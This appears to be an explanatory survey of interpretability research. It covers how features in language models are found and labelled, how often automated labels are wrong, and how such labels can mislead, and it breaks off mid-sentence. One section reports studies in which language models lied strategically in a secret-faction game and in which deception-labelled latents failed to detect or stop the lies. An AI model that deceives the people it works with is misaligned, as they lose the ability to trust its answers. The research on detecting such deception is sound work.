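|---|---|
| Time of day | Shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, when neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart; "very rainy" caused similar shifts |
| Doubt about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" | Activations mostly moved towards the centre of the circle, not round it |
| Some other aspect of ordinary web text | Seven separate clusters, once the researchers had subtracted the effect of the preceding words |

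A further experiment made it unlikely that the small shifts represented time. The model completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction off the circle, taken from the difference between early and late times, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

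The weekdays in these models seem to be discrete, as a programmer would expect, and the time is represented elsewhere. But there are only seven weekdays, and Gupta and colleagues point out that a concept that varies continuously, like colour, may behave differently. They also caution that the staircase is partly due to the model's tendency to output the names of days.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites growing evidence that many concepts form continuous curves or surfaces. It shows that an SAE can capture such a surface in two ways. A small group of latents can work together as coordinates for the whole surface, or many latents can each cover a patch of it, like tiles. For a scale of temperatures, the tiles might be "about 10 degrees", "about 15 degrees" and so on. Each label could be accurate, but nothing about temperature determines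 how many tiles there should be or where one ends. Two SAEs could easily learn different tiles, which is another reason to expect results to differ between seeds.

### More than one correct list

A list of features may also be correct without naming the things the network computes with. Imagine a network that sorts pictures into blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. One layer computes how red and how cube-shaped the object is, and the next layer combines the two. A programmer would describe the earlier layer with two variables, `redness` and `cubeness`.

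The layer could also be described accurately as having four kinds of state, one for each kind of object. If there were only 20 pictures, one could list 20 states, one for each picture. All three lists predict the network's answers to those pictures, but they differ when someone shows the network a red pyramid. The list of two variables implies that the network will register the red, while the list of four objects has no entry for a red pyramid.

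An SAE might well find the four objects, just as it might find nine coloured shapes instead of three colours and three shapes. Such a list could still help testers. If they can show that the network treats all red cubes alike, they need to try only a few, just as programmers test a function on one or two examples of each kind of input. Some things also have no description shorter than a list. For example, a network that can give the birthdays of a thousand celebrities has probably stored a thousand separate facts.

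### Atoms and molecules

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that there is one right list. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed dictionary:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $z_i(x)$ is its strength in the input $x$. The $M$ features on the list are the atoms, and at most $K$ of them are present at once. Their directions differ enough that the strengths can be recovered from the sum.

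If the atoms occur in every combination of $K$ and at sufficiently varied strengths, the list is provably unique in the sense that no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly while using fewer entries at a time. A shorter dictionary would have to use at least $2K$ entries at once for some inputs.

The theorem depends heavily on how varied the inputs are. The nine coloured shapes seem to be a counterexample because each object can be described with one entry instead of two, but in that example every blue square is equally blue and equally square, and no object is both red and blue. If one object were strongly blue and faintly square, and another faintly blue and strongly square, a single "blue square" direction couldn't describe both. It's hard to know whether real text is varied enough for the theorem to apply.

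Real SAEs also have far fewer entries than there are likely to be atoms. For these, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. With atoms numbered from the most common to the rarest, and $p_i$ as the share of inputs that contain atom $i$, a well-trained SAE with $m$ latents will find that atom if

$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant. In other words, an atom must be common enough compared with all the atoms beyond the first $m$ put together. A larger SAE should find the same common atoms as a smaller one and then some rarer ones. The guarantee is rather weak. If frequency falls with the square of an atom's rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of $m$. That is in the region of 360 for an SAE with 131,072 latents, give or take a constant factor. The researchers' simulated SAEs found many more than the theorem guarantees.

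The theory makes three predictions, which were tested on two embedding models, networks that turn a whole text into one list of numbers. The tests used SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on 90 million texts.

If a network's features can be listed one by one, latents in small SAEs should reappear in all larger ones. About 70 per cent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in all five larger sizes.

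**Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on different texts should share latents.** Between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions matched. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most, at most 15 per cent matched, and typically about 1 per cent did.

The third prediction is the most surprising: a general feature that splits as the dictionary grows **should come back when the dictionary is large enough**. The table gives the percentage of examples with each beginning that activated the general latent for the letter a:

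| Latents in the SAE | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 100 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

In the middle row, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had mostly replaced the general latent. In the last row, the general latent was back alongside the specific ones. Peng and colleagues explain the middle stage with molecules, latents that mix several atoms. An SAE with room for only two latents about pets may learn "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", while one with room for three can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat".

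They suspect the same of Anthropic's SAEs. Templeton and colleagues had noticed that the latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco, point in directions similar to that of the Golden Gate latent. According to the theory, these latents are molecules that share an atom for the area. The atoms would then exist, but the SAEs would have missed them because the penalty allowed too few latents to be active at once.

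The two large seed studies are less at odds with this than they seem. A lower percentage of shared latents can still be a larger number, since 30 per cent of 131,072 is about 39,000 and 42 per cent of 32,768 is about 14,000. The theory is harder to reconcile with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that the share of unstable latents in GPT-2 rose from 5.3 to 11.8 per cent when they allowed 80 latents to be active at once instead of 32. Peng and colleagues recommend this same change to counter splitting, and in their tests it made the split in the letter "a" disappear.

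Their first test is also easier to pass than it sounds, because it compares the directions of latents. The general latent for the letter a kept almost the same direction in the SAE with 2,048 latents, so it would have counted as the same latent even though it no longer responded to most words that begin with "ab". When the researchers compared activations instead, 60 per cent of latents persisted in one model and 66 per cent in the other.

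Peng and colleagues have tested only embedding models so far, and they use the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, which a larger SAE might split again. They reply that a few ordinary features can produce circles and surfaces if their strengths vary together, and they show small groups of latents that do this for dates and colours. Their theory is the best current reason to think that a canonical list might exist, but nobody has yet produced one for a language model.

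### Choosing a list to suit the task

Leask and colleagues did not find canonical units, so they suggest trying several sizes of dictionary and using whichever works best for the task. Programmers also choose how to represent a deck of cards based on the task, without worrying about which list of cards is the true one. A program that plays snap needs the ranks and can ignore the suits, while one that looks for a flush in poker needs the suits.

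A dictionary of features works well for finding or changing something in particular. It doesn't help someone who wants to prove that a model has no feature for deception, because a dictionary of another size, or one trained from another seed, might contain one.

One could also go back to the neurons, which are already part of the network and don't require a second round of training. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a transformer's MLP layers (the layers between its attention steps) describe its computations as sparsely as SAE latents do. This removes one apparent advantage of SAEs, but it doesn't make the neurons easier to name, since many of them are still polysemantic.

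### Turning activations into integers

Researchers can build a list of features into a network during training instead of looking for one in a finished network. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) does this with something very close to an enumerated type. Each layer has a codebook, which is a numbered list of vectors called codes. The layer compares its activation with every code, selects the few with the highest cosine similarities, and passes on their sum in place of the activation.

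Suppose the codes are the three arrows of the triangle, A, B and C, and the activation is (0.9, 0.3). Its cosine is 0.95 with A, −0.20 with B and −0.75 with C. If the layer can use only one code, it passes on A, which is (1, 0). This discards the 0.3 and any difference between a strong A and a weak one. If the next layer had the codebook, it could receive the integer 1 instead of (1, 0) with no further loss of information.

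The researchers added codebooks to trained networks, then trained the networks further to adapt them to the restriction. One small transformer had learned to continue sequences of two-digit numbers, in which each of 100 numbers could be followed by only ten others. With one code per layer, some codes came to represent particular numbers. For example, code 2543 in one layer responded to the 0 in 40. Such codes identified the current number with an average precision of 97.1 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best neurons. When the researchers swapped in the codes for a different number, the network continued the sequence as if that number had been in the input.

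The restriction made the network less accurate, however. The original network chose a permitted next number 96.8 per cent of the time, but the version with one code in every part of each layer did so only 63.7 per cent of the time. Using 128 codes at a time raised this to 95.8 per cent, but a layer's state was then a combination of 128 codes rather than one value from a short list. A single code was nearly enough when the codebooks were only in the attention heads, with 96.4 per cent of choices permitted.

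Tamkin and colleagues also added codebooks to the attention heads of a language model with 410 million parameters (its weights and offsets). With eight codes at a time, this reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 50.5 to 46.7 per cent, about the accuracy of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. The codes are discrete and anyone can list them, but like latents, they have no names at first.

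### Networks with most of their weights removed

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. A neuron with few connections can't easily share a concept with many other neurons, so training favors keeping concepts separate.

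To test this, they chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining part was about one-sixteenth the size of the part left in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where the network uses it. A programmer could reasonably call these units `is_quote` and `quote_type`.

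Other units are more complicated. To close a list in Python, the network has to detect whether the list is inside another list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a higher average means deeper nesting. One unit holds this average, which is a quantity, so a list of on-or-off features would lose information. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would lower the average and predicted that the network would then leave out the second closing bracket. The network made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

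These sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones with the same ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt they will ever match the most capable models. For harder tasks, some concepts are still spread over several units that also do other things. The researchers have begun to link sparse networks to ordinary ones, so that a change to `quote_type` in the sparse network produces a matching change in the ordinary one.

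Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the smaller circuits but found a problem with the method used to extract them. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the network had to continue with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The network had no reason to have learned this rule, yet removing parts of the network left a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 units.

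Removing a unit's neighbours could also change its meaning. One unit responded to men's names in the full network and, with the opposite sign, to women's names in the extracted circuit. A label based on the circuit would be wrong for the full network. Drori blames the extraction method and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is a good idea.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided extraction by examining one weight at a time in the full network. They set a weight to zero, noted where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short Python rule for when the weight matters. One rule was that the weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from". To test a rule, they switched the weight off everywhere except where the rule applied. If the rule is good, this restores most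 of the lost performance, while switching the weight on only where the rule does not apply restores very little.

On text that the language model had not seen, rules for when a weight matters held up reliably for 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6 per cent in another sparse model. The figures for two ordinary models were 1.5 and 0.4 per cent. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so weights that depend on meaning or distant text would have failed the test even if they had a simple explanation. Even a successful rule does not explain what the weight does.

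One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and "number" would be a natural name for it. It has only nine nonzero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers, others for two-digit numbers and others for three-digit numbers, so even a unit that is separate in the network can be split further.

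## How features get labels and how often the labels are wrong

A person could label the neuron in OpenAI's sparse model "number" after reading a few dozen examples. That is impractical for 34 million latents, so language models now write and check most labels. The argument's third premise, that a short name can correctly convey what a number stands for, depends in practice on how well they do these two tasks.

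### How a language model writes a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) established the usual method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 label the neurons of an older and much smaller model, GPT-2 XL:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on a large collection of texts and pick out the passages that activate a neuron most.
2. Show GPT-4 these passages with the neuron's activations, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
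3. Give GPT-4 the description and some passages without the activations, and have it predict the activation on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the label's score.

In the sentence "A bridge crosses the river", a neuron's activation might be 8 on "bridge" and 0 on the other four words. Given the label "bridges", GPT-4 might predict 10 on "bridge" and 0 elsewhere. Correlation ignores scale, so the score would be a perfect 1. Given the label "bridges and rivers", GPT-4 might also predict 10 on "river", and the score would fall to 0.61.

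OpenAI published labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority of the labels scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but most of those neurons were "not very interesting", and people still wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. Even a label with a high score may not explain what the network uses the neuron for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires (has an activation above zero) on full stops. Later layers could use it to start the next word with a capital letter or to count sentences, and "full stops" would be an accurate label either way.

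Simulating every token is expensive. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the method to SAE latents and looked for cheaper ways to score the labels. They had Llama 3.1 70B read 40 short passages for each latent, with the active tokens marked. At that rate, labelling a million latents costs about $200. Scoring them costs much more, even with the cheaper methods:

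| Method | What the scoring model has to do | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation on every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | Judge whether the marked tokens are the right ones | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Judge whether a passage activates the latent at all | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | Measure how similar the label and the passage are | About $50 | 0.32 |

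The label depends on which passages Llama is given. When it was given only those with the strongest activations, it wrote concise, specific labels that missed many of the weaker activations. Labels based on passages from the whole range were sometimes too broad to be of much use. One published label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", but the latent is active in phrases such as "forced to retreat" and "quickly circle back", which a person might have labelled "going back".

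Some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words associated with reputation but follows no simple pattern in the input. Its detection score was 0.6, not much better than guessing, so they also tried a score based on interventions, which measures how well a label fits the text the model writes when researchers change the latent.

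Current methods choose examples more carefully. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a procedure that sorts documents into groups by how strongly they activate a latent, with a separate group for those that don't activate it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reads samples from every group, writes a label of at most 20 words, and then tries to put 50 documents into the right groups using only the label. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses two models from different companies, which each write labels and test the other's. To make the test harder, some passages activate a different latent with a similar direction. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends treating every label as a hypothesis about the latent's behaviour.

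### Right 60 per cent of the time, or 12

A label can fail in two ways, one of which is easy to miss. Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 tokens in a text of a million. Its label, "famous bridges", fits 5,000 tokens, including 600 of the 1,000 on which the latent fires.

| | Label fits | Label does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Latent silent | 4,400 | 994,600 | 999,000 |
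| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

When the latent fires, its label is right 60 per cent of the time: the text does mention a famous bridge. But the latent fires on only 12 per cent of mentions of famous bridges, so anyone who assumed there was no mention whenever it didn't fire would miss the other 88 per cent.

A typical test would not reveal the 12 per cent. Suppose a researcher randomly draws 50 tokens on which the latent fires and 50 on which it doesn't, and judges correctly whether each one fits the label. About 30 of the first 50 will fit. The label also fits 4,400 of the 999,000 silent tokens, but that is only 0.44 per cent, so about four times out of five a sample of 50 will contain none of them. In that case the label is right for 80 of the 100 tokens and appears never to predict firing on a silent token.

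Finding the second kind of failure requires searching for mentions of famous bridges and checking whether the latent fires on them. If it fires only on the Golden Gate Bridge, a narrower label solves the problem. If it fires on some mentions of each bridge and misses others for no apparent reason, the latent itself is unreliable, and rewording the label won't help much.

### OpenAI's best labels

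In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's labels for both kinds of failure. They randomly chose 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one in a sentence. The researchers then checked whether the neuron fired. They also collected text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label fit that text.

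On average, the neurons fired on 64 per cent of what their labels named, and the labels covered 50 per cent of the firings, compared with 12 and 60 per cent in the bridge example. The neuron for "days of the week" fired on a Wednesday but not on a Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The labels did much better than labels paired with random neurons, which had almost no success. But these were the top 0.6 per cent of OpenAI's labels, and within that group, labels that GPT-4 scored higher were no more accurate.

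Huang and colleagues explain the high scores with the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "years 2000 and 2001". GPT-4 calculated each score from ten passages, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, there is only about a 0.5 per cent chance that any of the five random passages does, so the label would almost always get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

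They also tested whether the model uses these neurons for what their labels describe. GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers intervened on groups of neurons with related labels in tasks like this one, such as converting miles, changing the tense of a verb and naming the capital of a country. Intervening on neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as intervening on neurons chosen at random, except when the labels were about numbers. Choosing neurons whose activations closely followed the concept had a much larger effect. So the model's neurons did contain the relevant information, but the labels mostly failed to identify which ones.

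These results don't transfer directly to SAEs, because many neurons are polysemantic, which makes any short label partly wrong. Paulo and colleagues found that SAE latents score much better. Huang and colleagues also criticise labels for being vague, which is a problem for both neurons and SAE latents. More than 30 per cent of OpenAI's labels contain "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes lasagne. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a programming language, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim later did with their Python rules for single weights.

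### One neuron with three meanings

A label may also fit one collection of texts perfectly but be useless for another. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports this for neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a model that fills in blanks in text. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated the neuron most asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and were about historical events. In novels, they described someone taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket.

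To see how common this is, the researchers took 25 neurons and found the ten sentences that activated each one most strongly in each of four collections of text. Two people judged whether the sentences in each set had something in common, without knowing which sets came from neurons and which were random selections. Both saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the neurons' sets and 14 per cent of the random ones. But the patterns changed from one collection to another, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

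Random directions in the activation space did as well as the neurons, with patterns in 82 per cent of sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neurons" to mean entries in the output of BERT's last layer, where there is little reason to expect a single entry to mean anything. The patterns arise because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be close together and therefore alike. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so somebody who labels a direction from one collection may only be describing the sentences at the edge of that region.

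Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing labels on several datasets. They did not test SAE latents, which fire on far fewer inputs, but anyone who labels latents from the inputs that activate them most strongly can make the same mistake.

### Latents that miss their cue

In the bridge example, a low figure of 12 per cent could be due to either the label or the latent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separated the two in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by testing latents without labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. If all the examples mention watermelons, for instance, GPT-4.1-mini writes about watermelons, and the latent should fire.

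The researchers measured 2,061 of the roughly one million latents in an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of these, 1,347 had labels that scored at least 0.9. Most of those 1,347 fired on more than half of the new passages they should have responded to, but 82 (about 6 per cent) fired on half or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had simply written unsuitable passages, the researchers showed people a mix of real examples and new passages that had failed to activate the latent, without saying which was which. People rated 79 per cent of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the latent's other examples, compared with 83 per cent of the real ones.

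Latents were less sensitive in larger SAEs, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* reports a similar result for image models, using pairs of pictures that differ in exactly one attribute. Enlarging the SAE could weaken the match between its latents and that attribute.

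A likely cause is absorption. If an SAE has latents for both mathematics and algebra, it can reduce its penalty on activity by keeping the mathematics latent inactive whenever the algebra latent fires. The label "mathematics" would then be correct except for algebra, an exception nobody would guess from the label. The general latent for the letter "a" similarly stopped firing on words beginning with "ab". *DECODE* (2026) points out that tests of one latent at a time miss absorption, because each latent seems to have a single clear meaning on its own.

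The real sensitivities may be lower, because Tian and colleagues left out rare latents and those that need a long passage to fire. This removed 79 per cent of the candidates in the largest SAEs. They also report that GPT-4.1-mini did worse when it was given an automatic label as well as the examples. The labels were sometimes so general that they misled it.

Labels on Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers look up latents, have similar faults. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent labeled "third-person singular verbs" that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Text that a model wrote to match the label didn't activate the latent. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a latent that fires on phrases like "rather than", although its label is about technical terms in computing. Researchers chose these examples because the labels were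 wrong, so they are little evidence of how often labels are wrong.

### Scores that depend on the draw

The automatic scores meant to find bad labels are unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 latents at a time for two language models, varying the collection of texts, the random choice of passages, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the design of the SAE did. For simulation scores on the smaller model, the random choice of passages accounted for 59 per cent of the variation and the SAE's design for less than 7 per cent.

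Average scores hardly changed, because increases for some latents balanced decreases for others. But the ten latents with the highest detection scores on one random draw had no reliable overlap with the top ten on another. A researcher who selects the best-labelled latents for closer study may therefore be selecting ones that scored well by chance.

Fuzzing scores were especially unstable. Rewording a label without changing its meaning should not change its score, but when labels were reworded, only about a quarter of the variation in fuzzing scores came from lasting differences between latents, compared with more than 80 per cent for detection. Paulo and colleagues had found that fuzzing agreed best with people's ratings, so the method that agrees best with people may not be the most stable. Averaging over several draws would presumably reduce the randomness, but it would require more scoring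 runs.

### The 101 latents called "plural nouns"

Every test so far compares a label with one latent, but a programmer would also want to know whether the same name is used for anything else. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand in two language models. The experts used only 235 different labels and gave 101 of the latents the label "plural nouns".

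Identifying one latent among 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits of information. These labels provide 6.65 bits on average, which leaves 2.85, so someone who knows only the label still has to choose among the equivalent of $2^{2.85} \approx 7$ latents.

The count makes the labels look worse than they are, because the latents called "plural nouns" come from 18 different places in the two models. Someone who knows the model and the layer has fewer latents to choose from. Similarly, a large program may contain hundreds of variables called `i`, and nobody confuses them because each belongs to its own function. But nine latents in a single place shared the label "promotes plural verb forms", and a compiler would reject nine constants with the same name in one function.

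The experts often knew that their labels left out details. Their notes on the "plural nouns" latents mention algebra, scientific writing, several languages and a tendency to predict "are" or "were". Such details tend to disappear when people keep only the short label. McCann proposes testing a label on passages that activate one of two similar latents but not the other. If "plural nouns" were true of both latents, it would do no better than chance at distinguishing them, however accurately it described each.

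### UNDERSTAND and G0034

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976) gave programmers advice that sounds like the opposite of the rule against magic numbers. He criticized "wishful mnemonics", which the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's explains as names for what programmers would like their code to do rather than what it does. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show. McDermott warns that such a researcher "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself" (quoted in *wishful mnemonics*, 2023).

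McDermott's remedy was to rename the loop G0034 and see whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. The essay *Truly Part of You* discusses another of his examples, a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind:

`IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND)`

If a programmer renames `STATE-OF-MIND` to `G1073`, the program works exactly as before, but it no longer seems to contain any knowledge about minds. All of that apparent knowledge came from the reader's understanding of the English words.

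The two pieces of advice are compatible because a programmer who writes `SALES_TAX_MULTIPLIER` knows what the 1.05 is for, while one who writes `UNDERSTAND` is claiming that the program does something it may not do. Avidan and Feitelson's badly named methods had the same fault on a smaller scale.

A latent starts with the kind of name that McDermott recommended. Latent 31164353 has an arbitrary identifier, like G0034, until somebody labels it "Golden Gate Bridge". In the labeller's defence, they choose the label after looking at examples, whereas a programmer may name a loop `UNDERSTAND` before it does anything. The evidence for the claim about the bridge, which comes from other languages, pictures and steering, would also be the same without the label.

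### What "deception" would have to mean

A latent labelled "deception" is a harder case. Suppose a language model chose that label after reading passages that activate the latent, in which people lie to each other. The label describes the passages well, but it also suggests that the latent fires when the model being studied is deceiving someone. The passages are no evidence of that, because a latent for stories about liars would get the same label.

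DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested this with a party game in which players belong to secret factions. They gave each model a transcript that ended with the other players demanding to know its faction, when telling the truth would probably lose it the game. All 38 models lied at least once. In Gemma, latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate during most of the lies. The only one that activated reliably was labeled "secrecy in interactions".

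The researchers also turned more than 100 latents with deception-related labels up and down in Llama 3.3 70B, but the model kept lying about its faction. Using the same method on a latent about bananas did stop the model from mentioning them. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and they played as few as two games with some models. If the result holds, the deception-related labels described the text correctly but would have badly misled anyone who used the latents to detect lies.

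Another experiment on the same model gives the labels some support. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) also steered latents for deception and roleplay, including one called "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", a label DeLeeuw and colleagues had also tried. On 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the model scored 0.44 for truthfulness with the latents turned down and 0.20 with them turned up. So the latents affect whether answers are true, but repeating a misconception is different from lying, and turning the latents up may just have made the answers worse.

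Berg and colleagues draw a much bolder conclusion from the same latents. They had the model focus on its own focusing and then asked whether it was conscious. It said yes in 96 per cent of trials with the latents turned down and 16 per cent with them turned up. Taken at face value, they argue, this suggests that the model may be playing a role when it denies being conscious. McDermott's test replaces the label with an arbitrary name, so the finding becomes "Turning down G0034 makes the model claim to be conscious more often." That is still an interesting result, but it doesn't suggest that the denials are insincere. That inference depends entirely on the label, so it needs separate evidence that the label is right. The truthfulness scores are meant to provide this evidence, but they are rather weak support for the label.

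### How a latent could earn the name

McDermott considered the researcher guilty only "until proven innocent". A researcher could justify a latent's name by showing that changing the latent changes the behaviour the name describes. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) applies this test to latents from transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that learn to reproduce what a layer computes. The researchers gave a model a secret key and classed a reply as deceptive unless it revealed the key. They called a latent a deception feature only if steering it turned a deceptive reply into a non-deceptive one or the reverse, and 112 latents qualified.

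This is better than relying on a description, but it is still a weak test. By that definition, a reply that refuses to answer or breaks down into nonsense also counts as deceptive. A more accurate name for the latents is "affects whether the model reveals the key".

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) provides stronger evidence and did not start from labels. Luikham collected honest and deceptive replies from Llama 3.1 70B and used the average difference between their activations as a direction. The model had instructions to deceive in one set of prompts and only an incentive to do so in the other.

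Subtracting the direction derived from the instructed prompts turned 97 per cent of the model's spontaneous fabrications into honest replies, and subtracting the one derived from the spontaneous prompts did the same for 86 per cent. Some of this success could be due to disturbing the model in any way, since subtracting random directions of the same length worked for 35 per cent. The number of fabrications was small, and Luikham tested only one model.

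Even here, the label "deception" doesn't quite refer to one thing. On the reply tokens, the cosine between the instructed and spontaneous directions was about 0.5, far above chance (0.011) but far below 1. Steering behaviour can also justify a direction's label, but it doesn't guarantee that the direction is a good detector. The directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt. When Luikham trained a classifier on that token to predict spontaneous deception, it was right only 53 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50. A classifier on the reply tokens reached 93 per cent.

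### Names chosen in advance

Researchers can avoid guessing at names by choosing them before training. In a concept bottleneck model, one layer has a unit for each chosen concept, and the later layers compute the output from those units alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. One of their models graded arthritis in knee X-rays from signs such as bone spurs, and another identified birds from attributes such as wing colour. If the X-ray model misses a bone spur, a doctor can correct the value of that unit and get a new grade.

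People choose the unit's name first, much as a programmer does when declaring a variable called `boneSpurs`. They then train the unit to match the name, using examples in which people have marked the concept. But the match only has to be close, and the unit's value is usually a number between 0 and 1, which can hold more information than a yes or no.

Suppose two species of bird both have yellow wings, and the unit for "yellow wings" typically outputs 0.92 for one and 0.98 for the other. Both values indicate yellow wings, so the name is correct. But if the next layer treats anything above 0.95 as the second species, it is also using the unit to tell the species apart, which the name doesn't cover. Researchers call this **leakage**. A programmer could do the same by storing a price of £20 as 20.001 for members of a loyalty scheme and 20.002 for everyone else.

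Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 with a network that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. They gave it only two concepts, whether the digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5. For any other digit, both answers are no, which doesn't indicate whether the digit is odd or even. The network still did better than guessing because the exact values of the two units contained information about the other digits.

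Rounding every unit to 0 or 1 removes the information hidden in the decimals, but it often makes the network less accurate because the list of concepts rarely includes everything the task requires. Without rounding, correcting a unit can cause an error. Somebody who sees 0.92 on the "yellow wings" unit for a bird whose wings are plainly yellow might change it to 1, and the network would then identify the wrong species.

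## Features that existing words do not fit

The label "yellow wings" may not cover everything a unit does, but English has words for the concept. It also has the words "sales tax", so a programmer can replace 1.05 with `SALES_TAX_MULTIPLIER`. Some features may have no suitable label. The concept may be familiar but take a paragraph to explain, like the reason for 0x5f3759df. It may be one that people could learn but have no word for. Or people may be unable to understand it, just as a dog cannot understand sales tax.

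Researchers have many examples of activations that take a paragraph to describe. One small study of chess players suggests that people can learn some concepts that have no name. Nobody has yet shown that any feature is beyond human understanding.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without using human games. People already had names for much of what it learned. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for concepts that people did not have.

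AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations with the help of a network that judges positions. Schut and colleagues took a continuation that it preferred and some worse ones that it rejected. They then looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations that could explain the preference:

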